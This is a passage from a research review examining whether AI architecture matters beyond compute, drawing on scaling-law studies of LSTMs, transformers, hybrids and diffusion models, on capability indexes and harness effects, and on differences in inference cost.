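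These results come from transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. By the 6ND rule, the largest transformer took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, so the 2023 figure requires extending the lines by almost five orders of magnitude. Over that distance, small errors in slope change the result a lot. When Gundlach and colleagues kept the lines fixed at 10¹⁶ operations and changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

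The gain also depends on which model's compute is used as C. For the first two changes, the published fits give a gain of about 1,400 if C is the transformer's compute, close to the reported 1,309, but only about 230 if C is the LSTM's. The larger figure therefore applies to an LSTM developer trying to match a transformer of 2023, who would have needed about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. That is more than the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes "high-impact capabilities".

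The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because it had only one layer and its training passed error signals back over only 32 tokens at a time. Gundlach and colleagues found that one layer did better than two, but they also say they found very little research on scaling LSTMs and that thorough tuning might narrow the gap. However, all the models read only 128 tokens at a time, which may hide the transformer's strength in using long contexts.

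Other studies support the difference in slope. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that transformers and LSTMs improve differently with model size, and in 2021, Droppo and Elibol found that transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs in models of speech sounds. The reconstruction's agreement with the 22,000-fold estimate is weaker evidence, because Whitfill argues that selection effects may have inflated that estimate about tenfold. If so, the reconstruction accounts for more progress than actually occurred.

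Gundlach and colleagues also show that when scaling slopes differ, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline architecture. For a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, the efficiency advantage over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, while the advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. A forecaster who extends the 63% trend is mostly extending the growth in compute, and would count that growth twice if the forecast also included larger compute budgets.

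### Rebalancing size and data

The second change in the reconstruction was to the balance between model size and training data, not to the architecture. A developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, recommended using most of any extra computing power to make the model larger. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate this.

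Gundlach and colleagues work out the cost of the earlier advice from Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted law:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Under the 2020 advice, D grows only as C^0.27, so the last term falls as C^(−0.27 × 0.28), or C^(−0.076). Under the best allocation, both terms fall as C^(−0.154). At very large budgets the term that falls more slowly dominates, and the exponent in the formula for the gain is 1 − 0.076/0.154, or about 0.5, so the gain from rebalancing grows roughly as the square root of compute. The gain is modest at ordinary budgets; the full formula gives about 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 7 at 10²³.

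This assumes that developers followed first one recommendation and then the other, and Gundlach and colleagues say that for many models nobody knows whether they did. The earlier error came partly from how researchers counted parameters in small models. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) agrees with earlier work that much of the disagreement comes from whether researchers count the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. These make up a large share of a small model's parameters but a tiny share of a large one's, so the choice to count them can change the trend that researchers extrapolate from small models, even though it hardly matters for large ones. This is also a reason for caution about the LSTM result.

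### When the best architecture depends on scale

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google (2022) made a broader comparison in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*. They trained over 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, and then fine-tuned them on language-understanding tests. The architectures included several modified transformers, two convolutional designs and the MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention in the usual sense.

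The best-scoring design changed with model size. At the smallest size, the Evolved Transformer, which an automated search had produced, scored 57.1 on the SuperGLUE tests, against 56.9 for the plain transformer. At the largest size, the plain transformer led by 81.5 to 78.3. Of the ten designs, the plain transformer had the best scaling slope, though it was often not the best at a given computing budget.

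Some designs improved little with size, or got worse. The Performer replaces attention with an approximation that needs less computation, with the amount growing in proportion to the text's length. When Tay and colleagues enlarged it from their "base" size to "large", its loss measure improved by 2.7%, compared with 8.4% for the transformer. ALBERT, which reuses the same weights in every layer, got worse as it grew.

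Tay and colleagues gave all the models the same number of training steps and similar settings. This is fair in one sense, but the settings came from work on transformers, and a design can scale badly because its developers scaled the settings badly. Their results are good evidence that a small test can pick the wrong architecture, but weaker evidence of how well the losing designs could do.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the vision transformer in 2020 and found that it needed only a quarter to half as much compute as convolutional networks to reach the same performance on images. Many researchers came to believe that convolution could not compete at scale. Smith, Brock and colleagues point out in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023) that many comparisons between the two used an old convolutional network, the original ResNet, and that nobody had given a convolutional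 network as much training compute as the best vision transformers.

"ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale" describes training NFNet, a convolutional design from about the time of the first vision transformers, on about four billion labelled images without changing its architecture. NFNet reached 90.4% accuracy on the standard ImageNet test, up from its previous best of 86.8% without extra data. The paper estimates that this took about 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips, compared with the equivalent of 120,000 for a vision transformer that had reached 90.2% and 130,000 for another that had reached 90.3%.

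The result suggests that the newer architecture's supposed advantage came largely from more compute, more data and comparison with weak baselines. It doesn't show that convolution is better, because the estimates are rough and NFNet runs less well on other chips. Smith and colleagues say that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson", and that compute and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model, which they define as one that is expressive enough and passes training signals stably through its layers. But architecture still matters a good deal under that condition, since researchers often learn only afterwards which designs meet it.

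### Hybrids

Olmo Hybrid, the recurrent-attention model from the Allen Institute, gives a cleaner test of a recent architecture. Before the full training run, Merrill and colleagues trained transformers, purely recurrent networks and hybrids at seven sizes from 60 million to one billion parameters, with the same data and optimiser settings. They measured each model's loss at five amounts of data and fitted a scaling law of the same form as Hoffmann and colleagues', with separate terms for model size and data.

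The exponents for the three architectures were statistically indistinguishable. To get a more precise comparison, Merrill and colleagues set all the exponents to 0.22 and fitted only the other constants. The multiplier on the data term was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid, and the uncertainty ranges did not overlap. By the algebra above, this 12% difference means the transformer needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as much data as the hybrid to bring that term down to the same value.

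The results of the seven-billion-parameter run agree fairly well. Olmo Hybrid reached the same loss on web text as Olmo 3 with 35% fewer tokens, making it about 1.5 times as token-efficient. It reached the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer tokens, making it almost twice as efficient on that measure.

Merrill and colleagues also project that the saving in data will rise from 1.3-fold at one billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion. This projection is less certain because it uses the looser fit, in which the exponents could vary. At 10²² operations, the same fit predicts that the hybrid's loss will be 0.042 lower, but the uncertainty range runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. When they tested their law on a 32-billion-parameter transformer, its prediction missed the true loss by about 0.03, which is as large as the gap between the two seven-billion-parameter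 models.

The paper offers a theory of why a better architecture might shift the line without changing its slope. The theory assumes that predicting text consists of very many separate skills, a few common and most rare, and that a model learns the common ones first. The slope then depends on how quickly the skills become rarer, which is a property of the text. An architecture that cannot express a skill compactly can still memorise many cases of it, but this takes more examples. A more expressive architecture therefore learns more from the same text, but the slope stays the same. However, one of the paper's experiments fits the theory poorly, because the hybrid scaled about as well without the feature that should make its recurrent layers more expressive.

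A second study, the Meta paper *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025), covers hybrids of attention and Mamba-2. The researchers trained models with about one billion parameters, all on the same budget of 4.5 × 10²⁰ operations. Some hybrids alternated attention layers with Mamba-2 layers, and others ran attention and Mamba-2 side by side within a layer.

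| Architecture | Test loss | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.750 | 52.0% |
| Mamba-2 | 2.736 | 53.5% |
| Hybrid, alternating layers | 2.716 | 54.0% |
| Hybrid, both within a layer | 2.709 | 54.9% |

For a given amount of computing power, transformers did best with about 20 tokens per parameter, Mamba with larger models and less data, and hybrids with a ratio in between. A comparison that uses the transformer's ratio for every architecture therefore slightly favours the transformer.

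The two hybrid studies got different results at one billion parameters. Bae and colleagues' Mamba-2 hybrids beat the transformer, while Merrill and colleagues' Mamba-2 hybrid fell behind it on a set of easy tests. The studies used different tests, data and versions of the Mamba layer. Gains this small seem to depend on such details, so neither study is enough to establish whether hybrids in general are better. Their savings in memory and running time, covered later, are easier to establish.

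### Text diffusion

Diffusion models, which fill in many words at once, are usually said to need 16 times as much training compute as an ordinary language model to reach the same loss. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, researchers at Cornell and Amazon trained about 1,700 models to find out where that figure comes from. With the old method, they found that diffusion models needed 17.8 times as much compute.

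About a third of this was a flaw in the measurement. The older studies scored diffusion models with an upper bound on their loss, which assumed that a model fills in words in random order. In practice the models fill in the words they are most confident about first. When the researchers scored the same models in that order, the multiple fell to 12.8. Changes to the models then reduced it further:

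| Diffusion model | Compute needed, relative to an ordinary model |
|---|---|
| Whole text at once, old scoring | 17.8× |
| Whole text at once, exact scoring | 12.8× |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6× |
| Blocks of 32, separate encoder and decoder | 7.8× |
| Blocks of 8, separate encoder and decoder | 4.6× |
| Blocks of 4, separate encoder and decoder | 3.0× |

Part of the saving in the lower rows comes from doing less diffusion. A model that works in blocks writes them in order, so with blocks of four it is much closer to an ordinary language model. Changing only the architecture, from one network to a separate encoder and decoder, reduced the multiple from 9.6 to 7.8 at a block size of 32.

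The slopes were nearly equal, at 0.0618 for the ordinary model and between 0.0624 and 0.0659 for the diffusion models under exact scoring. The whole-text model improves slightly faster, but its line would meet the ordinary model's only at around 10³⁷ operations if both continued. For any budget a developer could have, the penalty is close to a fixed multiple of computing power.

*Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares three kinds of diffusion with ordinary models at matched training compute. Its models, like the earlier ones, were all transformers, so the penalty comes from the way of generating text. That penalty can fall severalfold within a couple of years as researchers work on a neglected method, so a large early penalty doesn't mean a new design is hopeless.

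### Has anything since the transformer changed the slope?

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, argue that changes to the transformer can improve the exponent after all. Their main idea is to start training with a shallow network, while it learns simple patterns, and add layers later, when depth is more useful. They tuned the training recipe separately for each design so that none would look worse merely because it had the wrong settings.

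At 10²⁰ operations, a standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute as the growing model. That advantage rose to 1.8-fold at 1.2 × 10²¹ operations and is projected to reach 2.7-fold at 10²⁵. A much simpler change, which rescales the signal between blocks of layers and adds back an earlier signal, gave a 1.25-fold advantage at 10²⁰ operations.

They also report that their largest model, with 7.4 billion parameters, matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of tests using about 20 times less compute. But GPT-3 dates from 2020, and they report only a 1.8-fold advantage over a standard transformer at this budget. The remaining factor of about 11 must come from other improvements since then, including data and training methods.

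This result is close to that of Gundlach and colleagues, although the two groups interpret the effect differently. Chen and colleagues' gain grows by about 1.1-fold for each tenfold increase in compute, which they treat as a discovery. Gundlach and colleagues found exponents of 0.089 for an early transformer and 0.093 for a modern one, which also implies growth of about 1.1-fold per tenfold increase, but they concluded that post-2017 improvements left the slope almost unchanged. Over five orders of magnitude of compute, an effect of this size comes to a factor of less than two, compared with about 25 for the difference between the LSTM and the transformer on the same basis.

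The main results can be compared by expressing them as time. The last column of the table shows how many months of growth in compute, at 4.1-fold a year, would make up for using the worse method.

| Change | Gain in compute | Does the gain grow with scale? | Months of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer (Gundlach and colleagues) | 7.9× to 77×, up to 2017 budgets | Yes, strongly | 18 to 37 |
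| Four later transformer components (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.33× | Barely | 2 |
| Convolution to vision transformer (Smith and colleagues) | About 1× | No clear sign | 0 |
| Olmo 3 to Olmo Hybrid (Merrill and colleagues) | 1.5× at equal loss | Not detectably | 4 |
| Standard to growing transformer (Chen and colleagues) | 1.55× at 10²⁰ operations | Slightly | 4 |
| Whole-text diffusion to ordinary generation (*Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*) | 12.8× at 10²⁰ operations | No, it shrinks slightly | 22 |

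The move from LSTMs to transformers greatly changed how quickly language models improved with more compute, while most later architectural changes produced gains that a few months of spending could match. Compute can therefore substitute for architecture quite well among the designs that developers now take seriously. It was a poor substitute for the transformer, because a developer using LSTMs would have fallen further behind with every increase in budget. This is the only such case on record in language, which is far too few to tell how often they occur.

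A new case might also be hard to recognise because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, a design whose advantage appears only at scale could look mediocre in the small experiments that most researchers can run. Laboratories with the most compute would find it first and gain the most from it. Progress in methods has been much slower for smaller developers. At 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain from better methods at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip density, would give in ten years.

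### What the loss leaves out

Models with equal loss can differ in ability. In Tay and colleagues' experiments, a convolutional model with 2.3 billion parameters had the same pretraining loss, 1.75, as a transformer with 223 million. After fine-tuning, the transformer led 74.0 to 64.1 on SuperGLUE and 86.3 to 72.9 on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage. Tay and colleagues explain that some of these tasks require a model to compare two pieces of text, which convolution does badly. The pretraining loss did not reveal this weakness because it is an average over all kinds of text.

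Bae and colleagues found something similar. Mamba had a lower loss than their transformer for the same compute, but after fine-tuning it scored 13.1 on summarising government reports, compared with the transformer's 20.6. A forecaster could expect this weakness from the summarisation scores without knowing the architecture, so these cases weaken the case for using loss to measure capability more than the case for using capability to make predictions.

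Further training can also change which model performs better. After the main stage of training, Olmo Hybrid was ahead of Olmo 3 on mathematics but behind on code, 17.1 to 19.6. After the next stage it led on both. Gundlach and colleagues leave out reinforcement learning and harnesses, but they cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning models was worth about ten times as much pretraining compute, though each answer costs more. If that is right, this one change in how companies train and run models was worth more than the hybrid and growing designs combined, and it would not show up in pretraining loss curves.

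Operation counts also don't measure how long training takes. An LSTM has to process a text in order, so it can't use thousands of processors at once as easily as a transformer can, and it could take much longer to train with the same number of operations. The transformer's true advantage was therefore probably larger than its compute-equivalent gain. The supply of text could matter too. Chen and colleagues trained models repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens and found that a design that reuses its layers several times needed 2.2 times less compute than a well-tuned standard transformer. If developers run short of new text, the ranking of architectures may change even if compute budgets stay the same.

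It is even harder to infer societal impact from these experiments. Gundlach and colleagues measured the 7.9-fold gain at a loss of 5.3, which means the model is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely ones. Nobody would pay to use such a model, and we can't tell from its loss how much better a model would have to be to write a usable contract or a working program. A 1.5-fold saving in computing power might let a company release the same product a few months earlier, sell it for less, or train something larger. We can't predict from the scaling law which the company will choose or whether customers will notice.

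## Benchmark records across many models: can one score stand in for the design?

Models with equal test loss can differ in ability, so a forecaster who wants to ignore architecture needs a better measure of capability. Benchmarks are the obvious candidate, but there are dozens of them, and it is awkward to forecast with that many scores. The capability view would be easiest to apply if a few numbers could replace those scores and mean the same thing for every design.

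### Observational scaling laws

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) looked for such numbers in the records of models that others had already trained. An ordinary scaling law is expensive to produce because it requires training a whole series of models, and it applies only to that series.

The study began with a table of benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. A family is a series of models, such as Llama 2, that one developer trained at several sizes. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English.

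They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns that varies most from model to model, then the combination that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the top three together for about 97%. The first is roughly an overall average, the second gives extra weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming. Three numbers, S, could therefore replace a model's whole row with little loss.

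Within a family, these numbers rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, C:

S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f

The constants θ_f and ν_f differ from family to family, and they describe how efficiently each family turns compute into capability. The last step is to predict a model's error rate, E, on some other task:

σ⁻¹(E) ≈ β · S + α

Here σ⁻¹ stretches the scale from 0 to 1 so that a straight line can fit it, and β holds the weight of each component for that task. The equation does not include the family label f. If the equation holds, a forecaster who knows S gains nothing by also knowing who trained the model or how. The capability view needs this to be true, but the equation covers only scores on other tests, not effects on society.

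The equation predicted scores well when Ruan and colleagues tested it. For most tasks, they fitted it to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, then predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. These predictions were much more accurate than those based on training compute. Using only weaker models, they also predicted how well GPT-4 would do at tasks that require a long series of actions. They published forecasts in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models.

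Compute was a poor predictor because model families differ so much in efficiency, as four models from the original table illustrate. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, XWinograd tests understanding in several languages, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Model | Training compute (10²¹ operations) | MMLU | XWinograd | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 23 | 57.9% | 52.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 84 | 43.8% | 75.5% | 12.8% |
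| CodeLlama 7B | 106 | 31.1% | 73.0% | 33.5% |
| BLOOM | 387 | 30.9% | 73.6% | 12.2% |

BLOOM was trained with 17 times as much compute as Phi-2 and scored about half as well on MMLU. But Phi-2 did little better than guessing on XWinograd, where the weakest models score around 50%. BLOOM's developers trained it on many languages, while Phi-2's relied heavily on synthetic text. CodeLlama is Llama 2 with further training on code, which made it much better at programming and worse at general knowledge. All four models are transformers, so a buyer who needed one for Swahili or Python would have learned nothing from the architecture and would have done much better to look at the training data.

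The 97% figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because the largest model in the table used almost 50,000 times as much compute as the smallest. Across that range, nearly all scores rise together, as height, vocabulary and strength do among children aged two to eighteen. The overall average would explain much less among models of similar strength, which are the ones customers usually choose between.

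### Nearly every model in the tables is a transformer

All 21 original families used transformers, so the architecture hardly varied and the analysis could not measure its effect. The 20 models added later included Jamba, a hybrid of attention and Mamba layers, but one hybrid family provides little evidence about the effect of architecture.

The choice of benchmarks made a difference between architectures even less likely to appear, because none of them tests very long texts, where Olmo Hybrid differed clearly from its transformer counterpart. Ruan and colleagues showed that capability scores carry over between transformers with very different data and training, but whether they carry over between architectures is largely untested.

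More varied designs are beginning to appear in public rankings. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) lists Inkling 2 Mini, a "looped" transformer that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. The model scored only 20 on the company's Intelligence Index, but few models with so few active parameters do as well. In such a case, the design's effect is visible in the score relative to the model's size, but not in the score alone.

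### Is there one general ability?

Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures the trait it is supposed to measure. Kearns (2025) applied this idea to benchmarks in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis made public in 2026. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes detecting sarcasm and tracking swapped objects.

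Models that did well on one kind of task usually did well on the others. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, with pairs ranging from 0.11 (a task about sports and a puzzle about who is lying) to 0.93 (two tasks about lists of objects). When Kearns adjusted for the number of parameters, the average fell to 0.48.

A standard factor analysis of the same scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. Kearns argues that this factor mostly reflects model size, and that researchers who call it general ability are mistaken. His alternative model lets size affect several abilities separately. With it, he found two large factors, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variance. One covers simple tasks such as counting objects, and the other covers reasoning and common sense.

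The argument has some force, but size explained only 47% of the variation in the dominant factor. Size also predicted scores poorly: when Kearns left out each task in turn and predicted the best models' scores on it, the average error was 3.56 using size alone, 1.47 using Ruan and colleagues' method and 1.16 using his own. So benchmark scores contain a good deal of information that a parameter count does not. The difference between Kearns's method and Ruan and colleagues' was not statistically significant, so these data don't show whether one general ability or several related ones would predict better.

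Kearns also writes that practically all language models today are transformers, so a sample of thousands of models still can't answer the question about architecture.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that two models that both score 0% on a test may differ widely in ability, and so may two that both score 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by linking benchmarks through the models they share. Suppose one model takes an easy test and a medium one, and another takes the medium test and a hard one. Because both took the medium test, both models and all three tests can be placed on the same scale. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

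The formula comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope α sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Going from 20% to 80% takes (2 ln 4)/α points of capability. WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but that rise takes about 35 points on WeirdML (α = 0.08) and 13 on ARC-AGI (α = 0.21). A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. At 167, it should score about 85% and 99%, so ARC-AGI would no longer separate the best models while WeirdML still could.

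Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together. It first adjusts multiple-choice scores so that guessing counts as zero, and it includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. The units are arbitrary. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and measures everything else relative to them.

The fit uses no information about compute, developer or architecture, which makes the index convenient for comparing designs. But because the formula gives each model a single capability value and treats any unevenness in its scores as noise, the index can't be evidence that one number is enough.

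These values come from several editions of Epoch AI's tables:

| Model | Release | Index value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

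Small differences in the table mean little. Epoch AI gives a range of 158 to 169 for Claude Fable 5, and new data can change the values of old models. Globaia, a website that republishes Epoch's data, lists GPT-4 at 122, almost four points below the value in the table. Such revisions are far too small to explain the overall rise of about 41 points. When Epoch launched the index, it found that five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time.

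According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. A forecaster who knew only that both groups were LLMs would have missed the difference. However, a separate Epoch analysis dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before that release, so either the date is imprecise or something else contributed.

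### The same score with different strengths

Models with equal overall scores can be good at different things. Epoch publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cyber security, and notes that a model might have the mathematics scores expected of a model rated 160 overall but an overall score of only 155. It also warns that a specialised model can get a low overall score despite being very capable in its own field.

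Cost can differ too. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same score on its Intelligence Index, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63. A company with a million such tasks would save more than $4 million by choosing Astra, which it couldn't learn from the index. Astra also had a hallucination rate of 51% on Artificial Analysis's knowledge test, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, this is the share it gets wrong instead of declining to answer. A law firm might care more about that improvement than any change in the overall score.

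A sensible response is to use a different score for each kind of work. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indexes for fields such as law, health care and finance, which weight each ability by how often people in that field need it. Separate scores are less simple than one number, but they still need no information about architecture.

### One model, two harnesses

A larger problem is that any single score may depend on the software around the model. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses and published both sets of results on the same day. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories so the model can keep using earlier work.

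The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different reasoning settings, so the full results make a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Better software helped Astra more than extra computing power did. Astra did better with the Provider Adapter at the lowest effort setting than with the Standard harness at the highest. At maximum effort, the run cost about $17,300 with the adapter and $26,100 with the Standard harness. Across the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

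The model still mattered a great deal. The Next Web reports that many news stories, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described how Sol gained from better software. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims to have raised Claude Opus 5 from its published 30.16% to 99.95%. This is a developer's figure for its own product, but it suggests that the effect is not limited to OpenAI's models.

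Astra's network was the same in both columns of the table, so neither its architecture nor its training can explain the gap. The harness could reasonably be called part of the system's architecture in a wider sense, but the ceiling argument was about what a transformer or an LLM cannot do because of how it is built. If ordinary software can supply a memory that the network lacks, the product need not share the network's limit. The Provider Adapter carries information forward from earlier steps, loosely as a recurrent layer does inside a network.

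The result also complicates the capability view, because Astra has no single score on this benchmark. Defining capability as performance "with stated tools" handles this, but forecasters then have to choose the conditions. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. The harness most similar to the software customers will use is a better guide to what they will achieve. Even then, ARC Prize notes that its games, unlike most work, have fixed rules and definite goals.

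ARC Prize had also expected AI to need many more actions than people to learn an unfamiliar game. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is evidence against the idea that such systems need enormous amounts of practice to learn new tasks, at least in games this small.

### Which parts of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model mattered

The best way to learn whether a model's design explains its score is to remove parts of the design and test the model again. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small network from Sapient Intelligence, attracted a lot of attention in 2025 because it did surprisingly well on the original ARC puzzles without learning from internet text. Its brain-inspired design has two connected modules, one for slow, abstract planning and one for fast, detailed work.

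ARC Prize researchers ran ablations on the model that year. When they replaced its two-module design with an ordinary transformer of similar size, performance barely changed. Much of the gain came from an outer loop that repeatedly feeds the model's draft answer back into it to be improved. Training on altered copies of the puzzles, such as ones with rotated grids or swapped colours, was also essential. The model was trained on example pairs from the same puzzles it was later tested on, so its score was weak evidence of a general ability to reason.

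The feature that gave the model its name therefore contributed little compared with a procedure that could work with other networks. The later Tiny Recursive Model kept the repeated revision but used a simpler network. Similarly, ARC Prize (2026) reports that one of the winning entries in the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest, a harness built around an open model from OpenAI, scored best with all of its extra machinery turned off.

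## What architecture changes when capability is equal

Two AI systems with different architectures can do the same tasks equally well but still differ in what they cost to run, what hardware they need, whether they keep learning after release and whether people can read their reasoning. Any of these differences could change who uses a system or what goes wrong with it, so architecture could affect society even when capability is equal.

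### Cost and speed

Attention links each token to all the earlier ones, so it processes about 500,000 pairs in a text of 1,000 tokens and about 50 million in a text of 10,000. Making the text ten times longer therefore takes about a hundred times as much work with attention, but only ten times as much with a recurrent layer, including a state-space layer such as Mamba.

The gap is small for short texts, because most of a transformer's computation there goes into other parts of the network. When Bae and colleagues trained models with one billion parameters on 60 billion tokens, in stretches of about 8,000 tokens, the transformer needed 4.5 × 10²⁰ operations and Mamba 3.7 × 10²⁰. Suppose the whole difference of 0.8 comes from the pairs. With the same total number of tokens in stretches k times as long, the transformer would need

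(3.7 + 0.8k) / 3.7

times as much computation as Mamba. That is 1.2 times at 8,000 tokens, 2.7 times at 64,000 and about 29 times at a million. A chatbot that answers short questions would gain little from the change, while a programming agent that keeps a million tokens of code and notes in view could gain a great deal.

Actual running times follow a similar pattern. *Mamba-3* (2026) compares a transformer and a recurrent model, each with 1.5 billion parameters and trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The transformer averaged 55.4% on a set of standard tests, and the recurrent model averaged 56.4%. The paper also reports how long one NVIDIA H100 chip takes to read 128 texts at once and then write the same number of tokens for each, but the speed test uses a slightly smaller transformer, Llama-3.2-1B.

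| Tokens read, then written | Transformer | Mamba-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4.5 seconds | 4.4 seconds |
| 2,048 | 20.4 seconds | 17.6 seconds |
| 4,096 | 58.6 seconds | 35.1 seconds |
| 16,384 | 976.5 seconds | 140.6 seconds |

When the length quadruples between the last two rows, the transformer's time rises almost 17-fold and Mamba-3's rises fourfold. The transformer's last figure is an estimate scaled up from 16 texts, because 128 did not fit in the chip's memory. All of Mamba-3's advantage at the longest length comes from writing. The transformer reads the longest texts faster, in 12.2 seconds against 16.2, but for each new token it writes, it has to process the data it has stored about all the earlier ones.

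Assuming the chip costs $3 an hour, a million of the longest jobs would cost about $6,400 with the transformer and $900 with Mamba-3. Both come to less than a cent per job, so the difference would matter to a company with a huge volume of work or a much larger model, but hardly to someone with a few reports to write.

Software can affect a model's speed as much as its architecture does. In *Benchmarking the Computational and Representational Efficiency of State Space Models against Transformers*, Koledoye, Unachukwu and colleagues (2026) found Mamba 10.67 times faster than a transformer at reading 4,096 tokens, but in the *Mamba-3* test, the transformer read texts of that length in about half the recurrent model's time. The result from Koledoye and colleagues is a poor guide to commercial systems because they used untrained models with 50 million parameters, and their transformer ran out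 of memory at 8,192 tokens, a length that well-optimised software would have handled easily.

Models with equal average scores can also differ on particular tasks. On a test of extracting facts from loosely structured documents, the transformer in *Mamba-3* scored 58.4 and the purely recurrent model scored 23.4, so a company that chose the recurrent model to save money would get worse results when processing forms. A hybrid with one attention layer for every five recurrent ones scored 65.9. Hybrids are therefore a fairer test of how architecture matters when capability is equal, and NVIDIA has published several comparisons. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* claim accuracy at least roughly equal to that of rival models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* gives newer speed figures.

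| NVIDIA's hybrid | Rival | Hybrid's output in the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | GPT-OSS-20B | 2.2× |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.3× |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen-3.5 | 1.6× |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Kimi-K2.6 | 4.8× |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | GLM-5.1 | 5.9× |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Qwen3.8 Flash-Next | 1.9× |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Qwen3.5 | 2.3× |

NVIDIA ran these tests on its own models, and for Ultra it ran the rival models on different serving software. Qwen3.5 is also a hybrid, so the choice between a hybrid and a pure transformer can't explain NVIDIA's lead over it. Storing the numbers in Nemotron 3.5 Super with 4 bits instead of 16 made the model 2.43 times as fast, with almost no loss of accuracy. That speedup is slightly larger than the lead over Qwen3.5, and it didn't require changing the architecture.

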